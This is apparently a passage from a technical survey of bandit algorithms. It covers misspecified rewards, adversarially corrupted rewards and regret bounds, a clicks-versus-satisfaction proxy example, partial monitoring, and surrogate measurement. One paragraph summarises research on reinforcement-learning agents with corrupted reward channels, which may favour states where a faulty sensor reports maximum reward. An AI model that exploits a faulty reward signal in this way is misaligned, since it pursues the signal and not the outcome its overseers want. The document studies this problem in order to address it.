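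The policy must estimate this formula from rewards that do not fit it exactly, so the proofs require a smaller $\rho$. Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when $\rho$ is at most of order $1/(d\sqrt{\ln T})$. Their phased elimination policy allows $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, regardless of $T$, and has logarithmic regret when there is a fixed positive gap. The proof works because the extra loss from the wrong formula is at most a fraction of the regret itself, so it cannot build up while the policy plays good arms.

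### Altered rewards

UCB1 avoids errors in a formula but not errors in the rewards themselves. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, had in mind fraudulent clicks, fake reviews and temporary disturbances, such as building work next to a restaurant. In their model, each arm draws a reward from its fixed distribution in every round, and an adversary may then change it before the learner sees it. The adversary sees the original rewards of the current round and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It also knows the policy's probability of playing each arm, but not which arm the policy will draw in the current round. The total alteration is

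$$C=\sum_{t=1}^T\max_a|\text{altered reward}-\text{original reward}|.$$

Altering rewards by a total of order $\ln T$ is enough to cause linear regret in policies such as UCB1, because they stop exploring an arm after only about that many plays. As with a confounded log, if the best arm's $m$ recorded rewards average $x$ below the inferior arm's mean, UCB1 avoids the best arm until about round $e^{mx^2/2}$. About $2\ln T/x^2$ misleading rewards are therefore enough to keep it off that arm for the whole run. Since each reward can change by at most 1, the total alteration is also of order $\ln T$.

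In the running example with success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, if arm 1's recorded rewards were 43 zeros, UCB1 would not play it again until about round one million. For KL-UCB, which explores less, nine zeros would have the same effect.

### What robustness adds to the regret

If the learner knows an upper limit on $C$, it can add $C/n_a$ to each margin of error, because that is the most the alterations can shift an average over $n_a$ plays. Lykouris and colleagues also handle an unknown $C$, by running several copies of an elimination policy at different speeds and choosing at random which one acts in each round. A copy that acts in a fraction $1/C$ of the rounds encounters about one unit of alteration on average, so its conclusions are reliable. It learns slowly, but when it eliminates an arm, the faster copies must drop that arm too. The regret is at most of order

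$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{KC+\ln T}{\Delta_a}\ln(KT).$$

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the multiplication of $C$ by $1/\Delta_a$. Their policy works in epochs of increasing length and estimates the gaps using only the previous epoch. It plays arms with larger estimated gaps less often, but it never eliminates any. Early alterations therefore have a limited effect on later epochs. The expected regret is of order

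$$KC+\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln^2(KT)}{\Delta_a}$$

for a fixed limit $C$. In the running example with $C=100$ and a million rounds, the part of the bound that contains $C$ falls from about 29,000 to 200, ignoring constants.

Later work removed the remaining inefficiencies. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists a 2021 bound by Zimmert and Seldin of order $C+\sum_a\ln T/\Delta_a$. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives a policy, SAMBA, whose regret matches the known lower bounds of order $\ln T$ and $C$.

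No policy can avoid the term of order $C$. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms with a gap of 1, whose rewards are altered so that the arms look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, and loses an average of $C/2$ in original reward. Regret measured with the altered rewards differs from regret measured with the original rewards by at most order $C$.

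An adversary who sees the chosen arm before altering its reward is harder to learn against. Di and Gu (2026) study this adversary in linear bandits whose rewards may also change over time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, up to logarithms, when the learner knows $C$. The $dC$ term matches the lower bound.

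These bounds are useful only when $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. If a measurement is wrong by 0.1 in every round, $C$ equals $0.1T$ and the bounds allow linear regret.

### Logarithmic regret in the wrong quantity

A site chooses between two headlines. It records clicks but wants satisfied readers. Headline A gets clicks from 30% of visitors and satisfies 10% of visitors. Headline B gets clicks from 20% and satisfies 15%. Every satisfied reader clicked first, so under either headline, visitors who click are more likely to be satisfied than those who don't. But ranking the headlines by clicks still puts A first, even though B satisfies more visitors.

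In the rewards UCB1 receives, A's mean is 0.1 higher than B's. By the 2002 theorem, UCB1 plays B at most $800\ln T+4.3$ times in expectation. In every other round it shows A, which loses 0.05 in satisfaction. The table gives the resulting bounds, with the loss from choosing headlines at random for comparison.

| Rounds $T$ | UCB1's regret in clicks, at most | UCB1's regret in satisfied readers, at least | Random choice, in satisfied readers |
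|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 737 | 131 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 921 | 4,540 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 49,400 | 25,000 |

After a million rounds, UCB1 has satisfied at least 24,000 fewer readers than random choice would have. A policy with a smaller regret constant, such as KL-UCB, would show B even less often and satisfy slightly fewer readers.

More data cannot correct this. A second site could have the same click rates, but with A satisfying 15% of visitors and B satisfying 10%. Click records from the two sites have the same distribution, so any policy that sees only clicks behaves the same way on both. It loses 0.05 on the first site each time it shows A, and 0.05 on the second each time it shows B. The two regrets sum to $0.05T$, so at least one of them is $0.025T$ or more. The KL divergence used in the Lai–Robbins proof is zero between the two sites' click distributions, so a policy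 cannot tell the sites apart however many times it plays. A hidden cause in an old log is easier to deal with, because new plays reveal the arms' true click rates.

As with linear formulas, a proxy causes linear regret only when it ranks a worse arm first. If B satisfied only 5% of readers, A would be better on both measures, and each play of B would lose 0.05 satisfied readers on average. UCB1's regret, measured in satisfied readers, would then be at most about $40\ln T$.

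### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is a general theory of learners whose feedback can differ from their losses. One table gives the loss for each action in each possible state of the world, and another gives what the learner sees. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) describes ordinary bandits as the special case in which the two tables are identical.

Whether learning is possible depends on what the feedback reveals about differences in loss. A problem is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that might be optimal, using feedback from any available actions. It is locally observable if, roughly, the learner can do this using only feedback from those two actions or from others that are no worse than both. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* proves that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes falls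 into one of four classes, according to its worst-case regret.

| What the feedback reveals | Worst-case regret | Headline example |
|---|---|---|
| One action is always best, so feedback is unnecessary | 0 | the site has only one headline |
| Locally observable | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | every reader reports their satisfaction |
| Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | a survey reveals satisfaction but annoys readers |
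| Not globally observable | order $T$ | the site sees only clicks |

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed a classification that researchers had built over more than a decade. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved the linear lower bound for the last class in 2001. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) finds the same classification when losses and feedback are linear.

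The rate is $T^{2/3}$ because each survey adds a fixed amount to the regret, even when the learner already has a lot of information. A fixed exploration schedule has the same trade-off and the same rate.

On one fixed problem, far fewer surveys can be enough. In the headline example, satisfaction differs by 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, surveying about 5,500 randomly chosen readers per headline identifies the better one with an error probability of at most one in a million. If they all answer truthfully, the site loses about 280 satisfied readers during the surveys instead of 49,400, plus the cost of the surveys. The number of surveys needed grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If the difference is unknown, the learner can keep surveying until the margins of error no longer overlap.

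### Measuring the outcome that matters

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose sensors or software sometimes report the wrong reward. Such an agent may prefer a situation where a faulty sensor shows the maximum reward even though the true reward is small. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly on these problems, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Everitt and colleagues find that when the errors are systematic, richer data, such as examples of good behaviour, can sometimes remove the problem completely. Making the agent's choices more random can also reduce the harm under some assumptions. In the paper's main example, random choice halves the loss per round, but the total loss still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

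The site could also solve its problem with a known rule for converting clicks into satisfaction. The rule would need a different proportion for each headline, because a third of A's clicks lead to satisfaction, compared with three-quarters of B's. A rule that used the same proportion for both would be another wrong formula and would keep A in first place. The site can learn the correct proportions only by measuring satisfaction for each headline.

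The proxy can still reduce the number of measurements. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee (2026) considers a learner that sees a proxy after each play and then decides whether to measure the true outcome, which it can do at most $B$ times in $T$ rounds. In the headline example, a visitor who doesn't click can't be satisfied, so the site needs to survey only those who click. This reduces the total number of surveys needed for the two headlines from about 11,000 to about 2,800.

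Lee proves that seeing the proxy before deciding whether to measure the outcome can greatly reduce regret. In one family of problems with two actions, the proxy does not reveal which action is better, but a learner that sees it before deciding can still keep its regret bounded. With the same budget, a learner that must decide beforehand has worst-case regret of at least order $T/B$. Lee's policy measures more often when the outcome matters for choosing between policies and when the proxy leaves more uncertainty about the outcome. In simulations, this policy had lower regret than versions that used only one of these considerations.
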